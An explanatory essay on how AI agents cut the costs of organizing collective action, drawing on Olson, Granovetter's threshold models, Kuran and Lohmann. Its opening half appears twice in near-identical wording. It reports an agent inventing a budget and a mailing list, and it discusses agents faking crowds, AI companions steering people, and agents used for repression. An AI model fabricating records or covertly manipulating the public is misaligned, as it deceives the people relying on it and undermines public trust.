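# AI agents and the cost of organizing mass collective action

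## The costs of acting together and which of them AI agents reduce

Mass collective action is many people working together toward a shared goal, as in a strike, street protest, boycott or petition. People without office or much money use it to put pressure on those who have both. To organize it, somebody has to write the appeal, find people who might answer it, settle what to ask for, arrange a time and place, and convince strangers that others will come too. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software, accounts and messages, with little human direction. Such agents can now do a good part of the organizing. The same abilities let a handful of people imitate a mass campaign, and let a government watch or break up a real one.

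How much this changes depends on why people who would gain from acting together so often fail to do it.

### Why people leave the effort to others

The American economist Mancur Olson challenged the long-held assumption among economists and political scientists that a group with a common interest would tend to pursue it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that bearing the costs of organizing is usually not worthwhile for an individual member of a large group. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, an entry for The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he has paid dues to the organization that lobbied for it, and one farmer's dues are unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. In a collective action problem like this one, a group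 would gain if its members acted together, but each member does better by leaving the effort to others. A member who takes the benefit without sharing the effort is a free rider.

An invented example shows how strong the pull to stay out is. A landlord with 1,000 tenants announces a rent rise that will cost each of them $300 a year. Opposing it costs each participant $20 in time and fares, and each participant adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of stopping it. If all 1,000 take part, the rise fails and every tenant ends up $280 better off than if nobody had acted. But for a tenant who weighs only her own money, taking part is worth 30 cents (a thousandth of $300) and costs $20. This is true however many of her neighbours join, so she stays at home. Her neighbours reason the same way, and everyone pays the $300.

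With ten tenants instead of a thousand, each would add ten percentage points. Joining would then be worth $30 against a cost of $20, and all ten would join. Olson argued that size matters because each of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of her own effort, while each of a million gets only a millionth. The philosopher David Hume made a similar point in 1740, when he observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. The claim about size is also the most disputed part of Olson's theory. Sociologists have objected that a larger group is more likely to contain a few people with the money or passion to carry the effort for everyone, and that those few may be enough.

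Large groups do organize, and Olson explained this by their use of selective incentives, which reward only people who do their share or penalize only those who don't. For example, a union may be able to make membership a condition of employment, and a farm organization may collect its dues from the rebates its members get from a cooperative. Olson added that people who are already well placed find such incentives more easily. Doctors and lawyers organized before most unions did, skilled workers organized before unskilled ones, and the unemployed did not organize anywhere.

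People also act for reasons other than money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists the wish for other people's good opinion, and for one's own, among the motives for contributing. But a dislike of being the "sucker" whose effort others live off can keep people from contributing even when it would benefit them.

### When people want to act but cannot find each other

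In a coordination problem, by contrast, everyone wants the joint outcome but lacks the information to achieve it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two friends agree to meet at the cathedral, but one goes to St Patrick's and the other to St Brendan's. Neither gains from missing the other. A thousand people who would each gladly march with the others have the same problem until they know the day, the place and, most importantly, that the others know too. A person's threshold is the number of others she must see taking part before she joins, and the distribution of thresholds in the group determines whether a small protest grows.

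Most real mobilizations contain both problems, and cheaper coordination affects them differently. It brings out people who already value taking part, but does little to move those who are indifferent. Suppose that $12 of the tenant's $20 cost is the time she spends learning about the campaign, reaching her neighbours and drafting a letter, and the other $8 is the cost of going to the hearing. If an agent does the first part for free, she would still spend $8 for a gain of 30 cents, so she has no selfish reason to go. But a neighbour with the same costs, who would give $10 for the satisfaction of standing with the others, would stay home at $20 and go at $8.

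Agents can also make it worthwhile for one person to organize the whole campaign. If that takes $3,000 worth of somebody's time, no tenant with $300 at stake will pay for it. If agents cut the cost to $100, one tenant might sensibly pay all of it herself, provided that her campaign raises the chance of winning by more than a third. Olson noted that the member with most to gain may provide a common good alone while the rest ride free, and a lower cost increases the number of members who could do so. The landlord, however, would gain $300,000 a year from the rent rise, so he could have afforded a campaign of invented tenants in favour of it even at $3,000.

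### What agents could do by late 2026

Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, describe the agents that matter here as a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, combined with software that supplies information, lets the model run code or operate other programs, gives it a memory and helps it plan. Asked for help with a meeting, a chatbot drafts an invitation, while an agent also sends it, reads the replies and looks for another room if the first is too small. Lazar and Cuéllar assume that agents carry out whole tasks unaided but that people still start and oversee them, which also fits most cases so far in which agents have tried to organize anything.

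The range of those tasks has grown fast. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, that length doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. As of late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

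Organizing people is messier than writing software, and the best-documented attempt by AI agents is already old. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four agents, each with its own computer and internet access, set out in 2025 to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. On June 18, 2025, 23 people met in a San Francisco park. The agents had written the story and slides, built a website and a sign-up form, publicized the event on Twitter and found a volunteer host there. They had also wasted weeks. One agent made up a budget and then a 93-person mailing list, which all four spent four days trying to recover. Their search for a venue went nowhere until the staff told them to choose a park. The agents could not make phone calls, and a text-message check blocked one of their invitations.

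Models have improved a great deal since then, and a late-2026 agent is unlikely to spend four days hunting for a file that never existed. The phone checks and the need for a human host depend less on the model's ability. In a later project by the same group, around February 2026, agents recruited 13 volunteers for park cleanups, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a model-written account that carries a warning about possible errors. A volunteer who had read the agents' material carried out the first documented cleanup on his or her own initiative.

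### The parts of the cost

Coordination cost is the time, money and skill needed to get people to act together, as distinct from the cost or danger of acting. Dividing it into parts is an old approach. In the mid-1990s, *Do Computer Networks Facilitate Collective Action?* applied the economics of transaction costs to email and newsgroups to examine whether they helped grassroots politics. Social media later made contact even easier and gave rise to what political scientists call connective action, which is mobilization through personal sharing with little role for formal organizations. Agents reduce more parts of coordination cost than those tools did, but not all of them.

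| Part of the cost | Effect of an AI agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing messages | Lowers | A model drafts, translates and adapts text at almost no cost |
| Finding and contacting people | Lowers | An agent can search, match and write to people one at a time |
| Agreeing on demands | Lowers in part | It can gather views and draft a common text, but conflicts of interest remain |
| Logistics | Lowers in part | It handles forms, bookings and reminders; people still supply the money, the premises and the hands |
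| Trust and commitment | Leaves alone, may raise | Promises between people hold a group together, and a stranger's message may now come from a machine |
| Danger of taking part | Leaves alone, may raise | Arrest or dismissal still falls on the person, and agents make participants easier to identify |

AI agents most clearly reduce the work of writing. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on campaigns in which AI writes the messages and real people post them under their own names, argues that AI helps people who hold an opinion but lack the skill to argue for it. This benefits people whose schooling has left them at a disadvantage in politics, provided the opinion was theirs to begin with.

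A field trial has tested AI agents as a way to find people. In June 2026 the organizers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Northern California where hundreds of people live together, gave participants personal agents. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a system that held people's profiles and intentions, looked for possible matches, and let the agents negotiate before either person heard of the other. The setting favors the method, since people who have chosen to spend a month together already have some reason to answer an introduction.

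It is harder to judge whether agents reduce the cost of agreeing on demands. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that agents could bargain on behalf of large numbers of people who could never all negotiate in person. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that AI can find wording a group accepts, not that it can get members to give way. In P2P Foundation Wiki's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination*, Timour Kosters, who helped to run the village experiment, cites a study of 5,734 people in which participants preferred an AI's summary of their group's position to the one human mediators wrote. He also cites an experiment in which a legislature of AI agents had to divide scarce resources and produced a 10,000-word constitution but almost no policy.

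Kosters warns that a group with agents "can match more people and build less trust". Armed groups need trust most, because a false partner can be fatal. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that AI could help such groups identify one another and communicate more safely. But it rates an increase in coordinated attacks as unlikely in the near term, because rivalry, ideology and mistrust persist and AI cannot yet replace a sustained relationship. It considers greater success a realistic possibility later. A tenants' association needs far less trust, but it needs some, and most of that comes from people who have met.

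AI agents could either reduce or increase the danger of taking part in collective action. *Puppets or partners?* suggests that agents trained on a censor's rules could help dissidents word their opposition so that it escapes deletion, and that releasing thousands of messages at once would protect people whom the state could punish one by one. Both suggestions are speculative. The hub that sends those messages could also add to the danger, because whoever runs it has a list of the people who agreed to post them.

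## The costs of acting together and which of them AI agents reduce

Mass collective action is many people working together toward a shared goal, as in a strike, a street protest, a boycott or a petition. People who hold no office and have little money use it to put pressure on those who have both. Organizers have to write the appeal, find people who might answer it, decide what to ask for, set a time and place, and convince strangers that others will come too. AI agents can now do a good part of that work. An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and pursues a goal over many steps by using software, accounts and messages, with little human direction. A handful of people can use the same abilities to imitate a mass campaign, and a government can use them to watch or break up a real one.

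How much this changes depends on why people who would gain from acting together so often fail to do it.

### Why people leave the effort to others

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that individual members of a large group usually do not gain by bearing the costs of organizing. Economists had long assumed that a group with a common interest would tend to pursue it. Olson's entry *collective action* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he has paid dues to the organization that lobbied for it, and one farmer's dues are unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. In a collective action problem like this one, a group would gain if its members acted together, but each member does better by leaving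 the effort to others. A member who benefits without sharing the effort is a free rider.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to stay out is. A landlord with 1,000 tenants announces a rent rise that will cost each of them $300 a year. Opposing it costs each participant $20 in time and fares, and each participant raises the chance of stopping it by a tenth of a percentage point. If all 1,000 take part, the rise is certain to fail and each tenant ends up $280 better off than if nobody had acted. But for a tenant who considers only her own money, taking part is worth 30 cents (a thousandth of $300) and costs $20. This is true however many of her neighbours join, so she stays at home. Her neighbours do the same for the same reason, and everyone pays the $300.

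With ten tenants instead of a thousand, each would add ten percentage points. Joining would then be worth $30 and cost $20, so all ten would join. Olson argued that a member's share of the benefit of her own effort shrinks as the group grows, from a tenth among ten identical members to a millionth among a million. This is the most disputed part of his theory. Sociologists have objected that a larger group is more likely to contain a few people with the money or the passion to carry the effort for everyone, and that those few may be enough.

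Olson argued that large groups that do organize use selective incentives, which are rewards only for people who do their share or penalties only for those who don't. A union has such an incentive if it can make membership a condition of employment, and so does a farm organization that collects its dues from the rebates its members get from a cooperative. Olson added that people who are already well placed find such incentives more easily. Doctors and lawyers usually organize before unions appear, skilled workers organize before unskilled ones, and the unemployed do not organize anywhere.

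The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists non-monetary motives for contributing, including the wish for other people's good opinion and for one's own. But people also dislike being the "sucker" whose effort others live off, which can stop them from contributing even when they would benefit from it.

### When people want to act but cannot find each other

A coordination problem arises instead from missing information, since everyone wants the joint outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people agree to meet at the cathedral, but one goes to St Patrick's and the other to St Brendan's. A thousand people who would each gladly march together face the same problem until they know the day, the place and, above all, that the others know it too. A person's threshold is the number of others she must see taking part before she joins, and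 how people's thresholds combine determines whether a small protest grows.

Most real mobilizations involve both problems, and cheaper coordination affects them differently. Suppose that $12 of the tenant's $20 cost is the time she spends learning about the campaign, reaching her neighbours and drafting a letter, and $8 is the cost of going to the hearing. If an agent takes over the $12 share for free, she would still pay $8 for a gain of 30 cents, so she has no selfish reason to go. But a neighbour who would pay $10 for the satisfaction of standing with the others would stay home at a cost of $20 and come at a cost of $8. Cheaper coordination therefore brings out people who were already willing but does little to persuade those who are indifferent.

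Lower costs can also make it worthwhile for one person to organize the campaign. If running the whole campaign takes $3,000 worth of somebody's time, no tenant with $300 at stake will pay for it. If agents cut the cost to $100, one tenant might sensibly pay all of it herself, provided that her campaign raises the chance of winning by more than about 33 percentage points. Olson noted that the member with the most to gain may provide a common good alone while the rest ride free, and a lower cost increases the number of members who could do this. But the rent rise is worth $300,000 a year to the landlord, enough to pay for a campaign of invented tenants in favour of it even at $3,000.

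### What agents could do by late 2026

*AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) describes the agents that matter here as a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, combined with software that feeds it information, lets it run code or operate other programs, gives it a memory and helps it plan. A chatbot asked to help with a meeting drafts an invitation, while an agent also sends it, reads the replies and looks for another room if the first is too small. The paper assumes that agents carry out whole tasks unaided but that people still start and oversee them, which also fits most attempts so far to have agents organize anything.

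The range of those tasks has grown fast. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete in about half its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would take. For the most capable models, that length doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. As of late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

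Organizing people is messier than writing software, and the fullest account of AI agents attempting it is already old. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four agents, each with its own computer and internet access, set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On June 18, 2025, 23 people met in San Francisco. The agents had written the story and slides, built a website and sign-up form, and used Twitter to publicize the event and find a volunteer host. They had also wasted weeks. One agent made up a budget and then a 93-person mailing list, which all four spent four days trying to recover. They failed to find a venue until the staff told them to choose a park. They could not make phone calls, and a text-message check blocked one of their invitations.

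Models have improved a lot since then, and a late-2026 agent is much less likely to spend four days looking for a file that never existed. The phone checks and the need for a human host depend less on the model's ability. In a later project by the same group, around February 2026, agents recruited 13 volunteers for park cleanups, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a model-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors. A volunteer who had read the agents' material did the first recorded cleanup without being asked.

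### The parts of the cost

Coordination cost is the time, money and skill it takes to get people to act together, as distinct from the cost or danger of acting. Researchers were already dividing it into parts in the mid-1990s, when *Do Computer Networks Facilitate Collective Action?* used the economics of transaction costs to examine whether email and newsgroups helped grassroots politics. Social media later cut the cost of contact further and gave rise to what political scientists call connective action, in which people mobilize through personal sharing with little role for formal organizations. AI agents reduce more parts of coordination cost than those tools did, but not all of them.

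| Part of the cost | Effect of an AI agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing messages | Lowers | A model drafts, translates and adapts text at almost no cost |
| Finding and contacting people | Lowers | An agent can search, match and write to people one at a time |
| Agreeing on demands | Lowers in part | It can gather views and draft a common text, but conflicts of interest remain |
| Logistics | Lowers in part | It handles forms, bookings and reminders; people still supply the money, the premises and the hands |
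| Trust and commitment | Leaves alone, may raise | Promises between people hold a group together, and a stranger's message may now come from a machine |
| Danger of taking part | Leaves alone, may raise | Arrest or dismissal still falls on the person, and agents can make participants easier to identify |

AI agents most clearly reduce the work of writing. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on campaigns in which AI writes the messages and real people post them under their own names, argues that such tools help people who hold an opinion but lack the skill to make a case for it. This benefits people whose schooling has left them at a disadvantage in politics, provided the opinion was already theirs.

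One field trial used AI agents to help people find each other. In June 2026, Edge City and the Cosmos Institute gave personal agents to participants in Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Northern California where hundreds of people live together. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a system that held people's profiles and intentions, looked for possible matches, and let the agents negotiate before a connection reached the people themselves. The setting favors the method, since people who have chosen to spend a month together already have some reason to answer an introduction.

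Whether agents make it easier to agree on demands is harder to judge. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes an optimistic case that agents could help people bargain their way out of conflicts that now leave everyone worse off. The evidence so far suggests that AI can help find words a group can accept, but not that it can get some members to give way. Timour Kosters of Edge City, in an essay in P2P Foundation Wiki's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination*, cites a Google DeepMind study with 5,734 participants, who preferred an AI's statements of their group's position to those written by human mediators. Kosters also cites an experiment in which a legislature of AI agents had to negotiate over scarce resources and produced a 10,000-word constitution but almost no policy.

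Kosters warns that a group with agents can "match more people and build less trust". This problem is hardest for armed groups, because a false partner can be fatal. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that AI could help such groups identify one another and communicate more safely. But it rates an increase in coordinated attacks as unlikely in the near term, because rivalry, ideology and mistrust persist and AI cannot yet replace a sustained relationship. A tenants' association needs far less trust, but it still needs some, and most of that comes from people having met.

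AI agents could either reduce or increase the danger of taking part in collective action. *Puppets or partners?* argues that agents that know a censor's rules could help dissidents word their opposition so that it escapes deletion, and that releasing thousands of messages at once could shield people whom the state would otherwise punish one by one. But whoever runs the hub that sends those messages may also hold a list of the people who agreed to post them.

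### Real crowds, fake crowds and the state

Agents lower these costs for anyone who uses them, so they make it easier to organize real collective action, to fake it, and to surveil and repress it.

AI agents help real organizing most where people had the will but lacked the time. Lazar and Cuéllar borrow Oscar Wilde's complaint that socialism takes too many evenings, and hope that agents will take over some of that work. They imagine civic organizations using agents to keep in touch with millions of members, test arguments and form coalitions. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) likewise predicts that broad access to agents that can manage activist campaigns will strengthen grassroots groups, but adds that agents could instead amplify the influence of elites. Olson's remarks on who organizes first lend some support to that worry, because a trade association with staff, dues and a membership list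 can put an agent to work the same day, while the unemployed have no such list.

Fake organizing is older than AI. Astroturfing, a pun on "grassroots" and a brand of artificial turf, means making a campaign run by a few people look like the spontaneous action of many. Some of what it requires has long been for sale. *Advocacy Programs, Hire Crowds and Manage Events*, the website of the American firm Crowds on Demand, advertises demonstrations, advocacy campaigns and crowds for hire nationwide. Hiring a crowd becomes astroturfing when the client hides the hiring. An influence operation is an organized and usually covert effort to change what a public believes or does. The two overlap. A foreign intelligence service that leaks forged documents is running an influence operation, and if it also invents a few thousand citizens to share the documents, it is astroturfing too.

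Agents cut the cost of faking collective action by a larger share than the cost of organizing it honestly. Invented supporters do not need persuading, quarrel over the demands or risk arrest, so the costs that agents do not reduce mostly do not arise. Fakers still have to get past platforms' checks on new accounts, and software cannot produce a crowd in a public square. Lazar and Cuéllar also warn that AI companions could win people's trust in order to steer them. This used to take a human being's time, but an AI companion could do it at almost no extra cost per target. They grant that nobody yet knows how well this would work, and point out that an earlier alarm, over AI-generated content bringing down democracies, had come to little by the time they wrote.

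AI agents make surveillance cheaper because they can read, listen and watch, combine what they find, and act on it. Repression also normally depends on officials to carry out a ruler's orders, and some of them hesitate, leak or refuse. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that agents built to carry out instructions would remove this check. Governments already use AI to monitor their populations, but as of September 2025, agents that identify dissenters and proceed against them without any official's consent were still a forecast.

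## How people's decisions to join depend on how many others join

When easier organizing brings some people out, their participation may encourage others to join or lead them to stay home. A tenant who would never go to a hearing alone may go once fifty neighbours have said they will, while another tenant may hear the same number and decide he isn't needed. Much of the theory of protest assumes that people react like the first tenant, but a field experiment in Hong Kong found that students reacted like the second.

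### A crowd of 100 people

The standard theory comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It covers choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each. For example, a rioter runs less risk of arrest in a large crowd than in a small one. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must join before joining becomes worthwhile for her. An instigator has a threshold of zero and acts even when nobody else does. Somebody with a job and a reputation to lose may have a threshold of 80 or 90 percent. Thresholds depend on the balance of costs and benefits, not just political conviction, so a timid radical and a bold moderate can have the same one.

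Let r(t) stand for the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) for the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. At the next step, everyone whose threshold the current turnout satisfies takes part, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Turnout stops rising when F(r) = r, meaning everyone the current turnout could persuade has already joined. Nobody leaves in this basic version of the model, so turnout always settles at such a point.

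Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people milling around a square. Their thresholds, measured here in number of people, are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join. This is a cascade, a chain in which each group of joiners meets the thresholds of the next, and it continues until all 100 are rioting.

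If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else needs at least two rioters and sees only one, so the riot ends there. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Because the two crowds differ by only one person, a crowd's behavior is poor evidence of what its members want.

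Few real crowds have exactly one person at every threshold. Granovetter also tried a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 25, and changed only the standard deviation, or how widely the thresholds spread around the mean. With little spread, hardly anyone has a threshold near zero and almost no one joins. As the spread grows, final turnout rises slowly to about 6, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Beyond that it declines slowly toward 50, because a very wide spread gives half the crowd thresholds too high for any turnout to meet.

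His formula shows that a small difference in spread can decide whether a protest fails or succeeds. With a standard deviation of 12, turnout stalls at about four people. With 13, it rises only from 3 to 16 in the first eight rounds, and an observer might well conclude that the protest was petering out. The next four rounds bring it to 23, 45, 94 and 100. The average willingness to join is the same in both crowds. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting the focus from the average level of interest in collective behavior to its distribution.

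Whether a riot grows also depends on who happens to be present. Suppose that 1 percent of a city's residents have each threshold from 0 to 99 percent, and that crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37 percent of these crowds contain no instigator, so no riot starts. Another 14 percent contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent, so they stop at one rioter. More than half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. Large riots become more likely as the number of incidents rises. If each incident has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one incident has a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, while a city with ten incidents has only a 35 percent chance. Agents that make it easier to call a gathering would increase the number of attempts. On this model, more gatherings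 would then grow large even if nobody had become more willing to protest.

### One fake participant, or a little suspicion

In the model, people's decisions to join depend on how many others they require to join first and how many they see joining. AI agents can change both. The following cases illustrate this with Granovetter's crowds but do not come from his article.

In the stalled crowd, the thresholds run 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99. Suppose that agents handle the travel plans, find people to go with and explain the legal risks, and that this lowers everyone's threshold by one. The two people who needed to see two others join now need to see only one, so they follow the instigator, and the rest join in turn until all 100 have joined.

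A fake participant can have the same effect without making it easier for anyone to join. Suppose the thresholds are unchanged and everyone believes that one invented person has joined the instigator. The two people with threshold 2 now count two participants and join. That makes three real participants, which is enough for the person with threshold 3 to join, so the crowd no longer needs the fake. If someone exposed it at this point, the other 97 people would still join, as long as the exposure did not make them doubt the real participants too.

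In this model, such doubt can stop a crowd from growing. In the original crowd, thresholds run from 0 to 99 and everybody joins. If people have heard about fakes and take 10 percent off whatever turnout they see, the instigator still acts, but the person with threshold 1 counts one participant as 0.9 and stays out, so turnout stops at one. A larger start would not help, because if the fifty people with the lowest thresholds were already in the square, the next person would need fifty, count 45 and stay out. An organizer could offset this by adding eleven fakes, because the last person would then see 99 real participants and 11 fakes and count 99. This would work only if nobody spotted the fakes and grew even more suspicious.

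One person can tip each of these crowds because their thresholds are finely balanced. If the instigator's most willing follower needed 20 others, it would take 19 fake participants to get that follower to join, and lowering every threshold by one would still leave the instigator alone. Organizers and fakers do not know the thresholds in advance. Cheap fakes let them try many crowds, but under this model most attempts would fail.

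### Whose participation counts

People do not give every participant the same weight. In another of Granovetter's examples, a woman with a threshold of 50 percent is in a crowd of 100 people, 48 of whom have joined. She would stay out if everyone else were a stranger, but she knows 20 people in the crowd, and 15 of them have joined. If she counts each friend twice, she perceives 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and she joins.

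Friendships can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter and his co-workers simulated random patterns of friendship in the two crowds of 100, the crowd that had stalled at one rioter rarely grew beyond five or ten. In the crowd that had reached 100, the riot usually collapsed, and for most of the settings they tried the most common outcome was a single rioter. A friend who stays out also counts double, which gives each person in a long chain of joiners a new reason to hesitate.

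*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) explains why risky action spreads differently from news. News is a simple contagion, since one contact is enough to pass it on. Joining a dangerous protest is a complex contagion, in which a person needs to see several of her contacts take part first. Several friends are less likely than one to be reckless or badly informed, and they will also be there if something goes wrong.

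Ties between distant groups spread news quickly, but they do much less to spread actions that people take only after several people they know have done so. Suppose people sit around a large circular table, and each knows the two people on her left and the two on her right. Each will join a protest once two people she knows have joined. If two neighbours start, the next person along knows both of them and joins, then the next, until the protest has gone all the way around. Now suppose one of the starters has an old friend on the far side of the table. News would reach the friend at once and start to spread from there, but she would not yet join the protest, because she knows only one person who has joined.

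When an agent writes to thousands of strangers, each of them learns the time and place from a single, distant source. That is enough for people who need only the information, but it does little for someone who wants to hear from three friends first, unless the agent also helps those friends find out about one another. Fake accounts have the same limit unless the target believes they are several different people he or she trusts.

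### Hidden opinions and sudden revolutions

Thresholds are especially hard to observe where speaking out is dangerous. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asked why major revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy ended, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive the unrest, and as late as December his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In 1917, three days before the fall of the Romanovs, the British ambassador reported some disorders in the capital but "nothing serious".

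Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means expressing in public a view that differs from the one a person holds in private. In his model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. Let S be the share of support that she expects the opposition to have, and let x, between 0 and 1, measure how far she privately prefers it. She supports the opposition in public if

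F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the reward for being known as a supporter of the opposition, and f is the reward for being known as a supporter of the government. These rewards include company, protection and a sense of importance, and each grows with the number of people supporting that group. N is the satisfaction of speaking honestly, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to her private one. As S rises, the left side of the inequality grows and the right side shrinks, so people with progressively weaker private sympathy for the opposition switch to it. The formula leaves out any benefit from the revolution itself because Kuran assumes, much as Olson did, that one person's influence on the outcome is too small to affect her choice.

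In this model, each person joins the opposition once she expects it to reach a certain size, and that threshold depends on an opinion she conceals. The model also assumes that people lose something by hiding their real views. This accounts for the shah's supporters who stayed loyal at great risk even after his fall, since those who sincerely preferred him had the most to lose by pretending otherwise. Because opinions are hidden, a government that most people privately dislike can look secure until a small event makes the opposition seem slightly larger and sets off a collapse. People respond to the size they expect the opposition to have, so fake opposition supporters could also start a collapse if people believed they were real, and fake supporters of the government could delay one.

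The theory explains past revolutions much better than it predicts new ones. Nobody can reliably infer people's private opinions from their public behavior, so a government that survives for decades may have real support or may only have been lucky. Such models still became one of the most prominent approaches in the debate over the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread through the Arab world from late 2010, according to *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012).

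People can also learn something new from a crowd. In June 1953, 500,000 East Germans revolted. The regime put down the revolt by force, and the country saw no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. In the fall of 1989, the people of Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on November 6, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later (Susanne Lohmann, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, 1997).

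Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) analyzes 42 of Leipzig's Monday demonstrations, which took place in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which people learn from others' actions what they could not find out themselves. In her account, each East German knew only her own grievances. The size of the marches showed how many others had grievances too, and so how bad the regime was, and the regime could not survive once this was public. Later marches shrank because they had less new information to reveal. Granovetter's basic model cannot produce this decline because people in it never leave after joining.

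In this theory, the effect of a protest depends on the gap between actual and expected turnout. A march of 5,000 can weaken a government that expected 500, while a march of 50,000 can end a movement that had promised 200,000. Moderates are the most persuasive participants because everyone expects extremists to turn up regardless. If AI agents make it easy to gather a crowd, people may come to expect larger crowds and would then learn less from a march of a given size.

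Coordination in Leipzig was also easy without any new technology. Lohmann notes that the German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his co-authors treat the demonstrations as a textbook solution to a coordination problem. People knew where and when others would gather, so nobody had to invite them. An AI agent that announced dates and places would have added little, because what people lacked was evidence about one another.

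### Several movements at once

In Granovetter's model, people have only one thing to join, but real people choose among parties, unions, campaigns and rival marches. *Competitive Social Mobilization in Threshold Models of Collective Action* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, January 2026) extends the model to cover this competition. It simulates N people who all start out alone. A person joins a group only if it already has at least as many members as her threshold, and she never leaves once she has joined. The share of people willing to join a group of k members is (k/N)^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how reluctant people are to join small groups. If a group contains a tenth of the population, 32 percent of people are willing to join it when γ is 0.5, 10 percent when γ is 1, and 1 percent when γ is 2.

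When each person's threshold stays fixed, the outcome depends on γ. If γ is near 0, people join any group that comes along, and the population splits into pairs, threes and fours. As γ rises toward 1, small groups become less attractive and one movement absorbs nearly everyone. At about 1, that movement suddenly disappears and almost everyone remains alone, because too few people are willing to join a small group. Threats against early activists raise γ, so Ishikawa and Fontanari warn governments that strong enough threats prevent any movement, but weaker ones may unite a divided opposition.

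The result changes when people draw a new threshold at every encounter. Ishikawa and Fontanari suggest that this resembles social media, where a person's willingness to engage shifts with their mood and feed. When γ is above about 1.5, one group gains a small lead, which makes it more attractive, and it eventually takes in nearly the whole population. When γ is lower, many small groups form and none grows large. Deterrence therefore backfires, and a state that wants to avoid a mass movement does better to make joining easier, so that people spread out among many small causes.

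This result comes from simulations of between 4,000 and about a million people, with no data from any real movement. Ishikawa and Fontanari consider fixed thresholds the more realistic case. The model also assumes that nobody ever leaves, which suits a civil war better than an online campaign, where people can support several causes at once and quickly lose interest in them. Still, the model describes a risk for organizers who use agents. If anyone can launch a campaign in an afternoon, supporters may scatter among hundreds of small ones, even if no government tries to divide them.

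### When a larger crowd keeps people at home

All of these models assume that participants attract more participants. Economists call such decisions strategic complements. Decisions are strategic substitutes when one person's participation makes another's less likely, as we would expect of Olson's free rider. *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand* (Granovetter and Soong, 1986) calls this pattern among shoppers a reverse bandwagon.

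Both reactions can occur in the same group. In a small model from Lohmann's 1997 essay, ten people want to overthrow a regime, and the revolt succeeds if at least three of them take part. Each person values success at 1 and has a cost of taking part, between 0 and 1, that only she knows. She joins if her cost is lower than the chance that exactly two of the other nine join, because only then does her participation decide the outcome.

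If each of the others has a 10 percent probability of joining, the chance that one more person's joining gives the revolt enough people is 17 percent. That chance peaks at about 31 percent when the others' probability of joining is 22 percent. At 50 percent, it is only 7 percent, because the revolt will almost certainly have enough people without her. Hearing that more people are coming therefore gives her more reason to join while the revolt is short of people, and less once it probably has enough.

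The same ten people, facing the same costs and the same prize, can also settle into very different outcomes depending on what they expect of one another. Lohmann finds three levels of participation at which everyone's expectations about the others turn out to be correct. In the first, nobody joins. In the second, each person joins with a probability of 3.6 percent, and the revolt succeeds about once in 200 attempts. In the third, each joins with a probability of 28 percent, and the revolt succeeds more than half the time.

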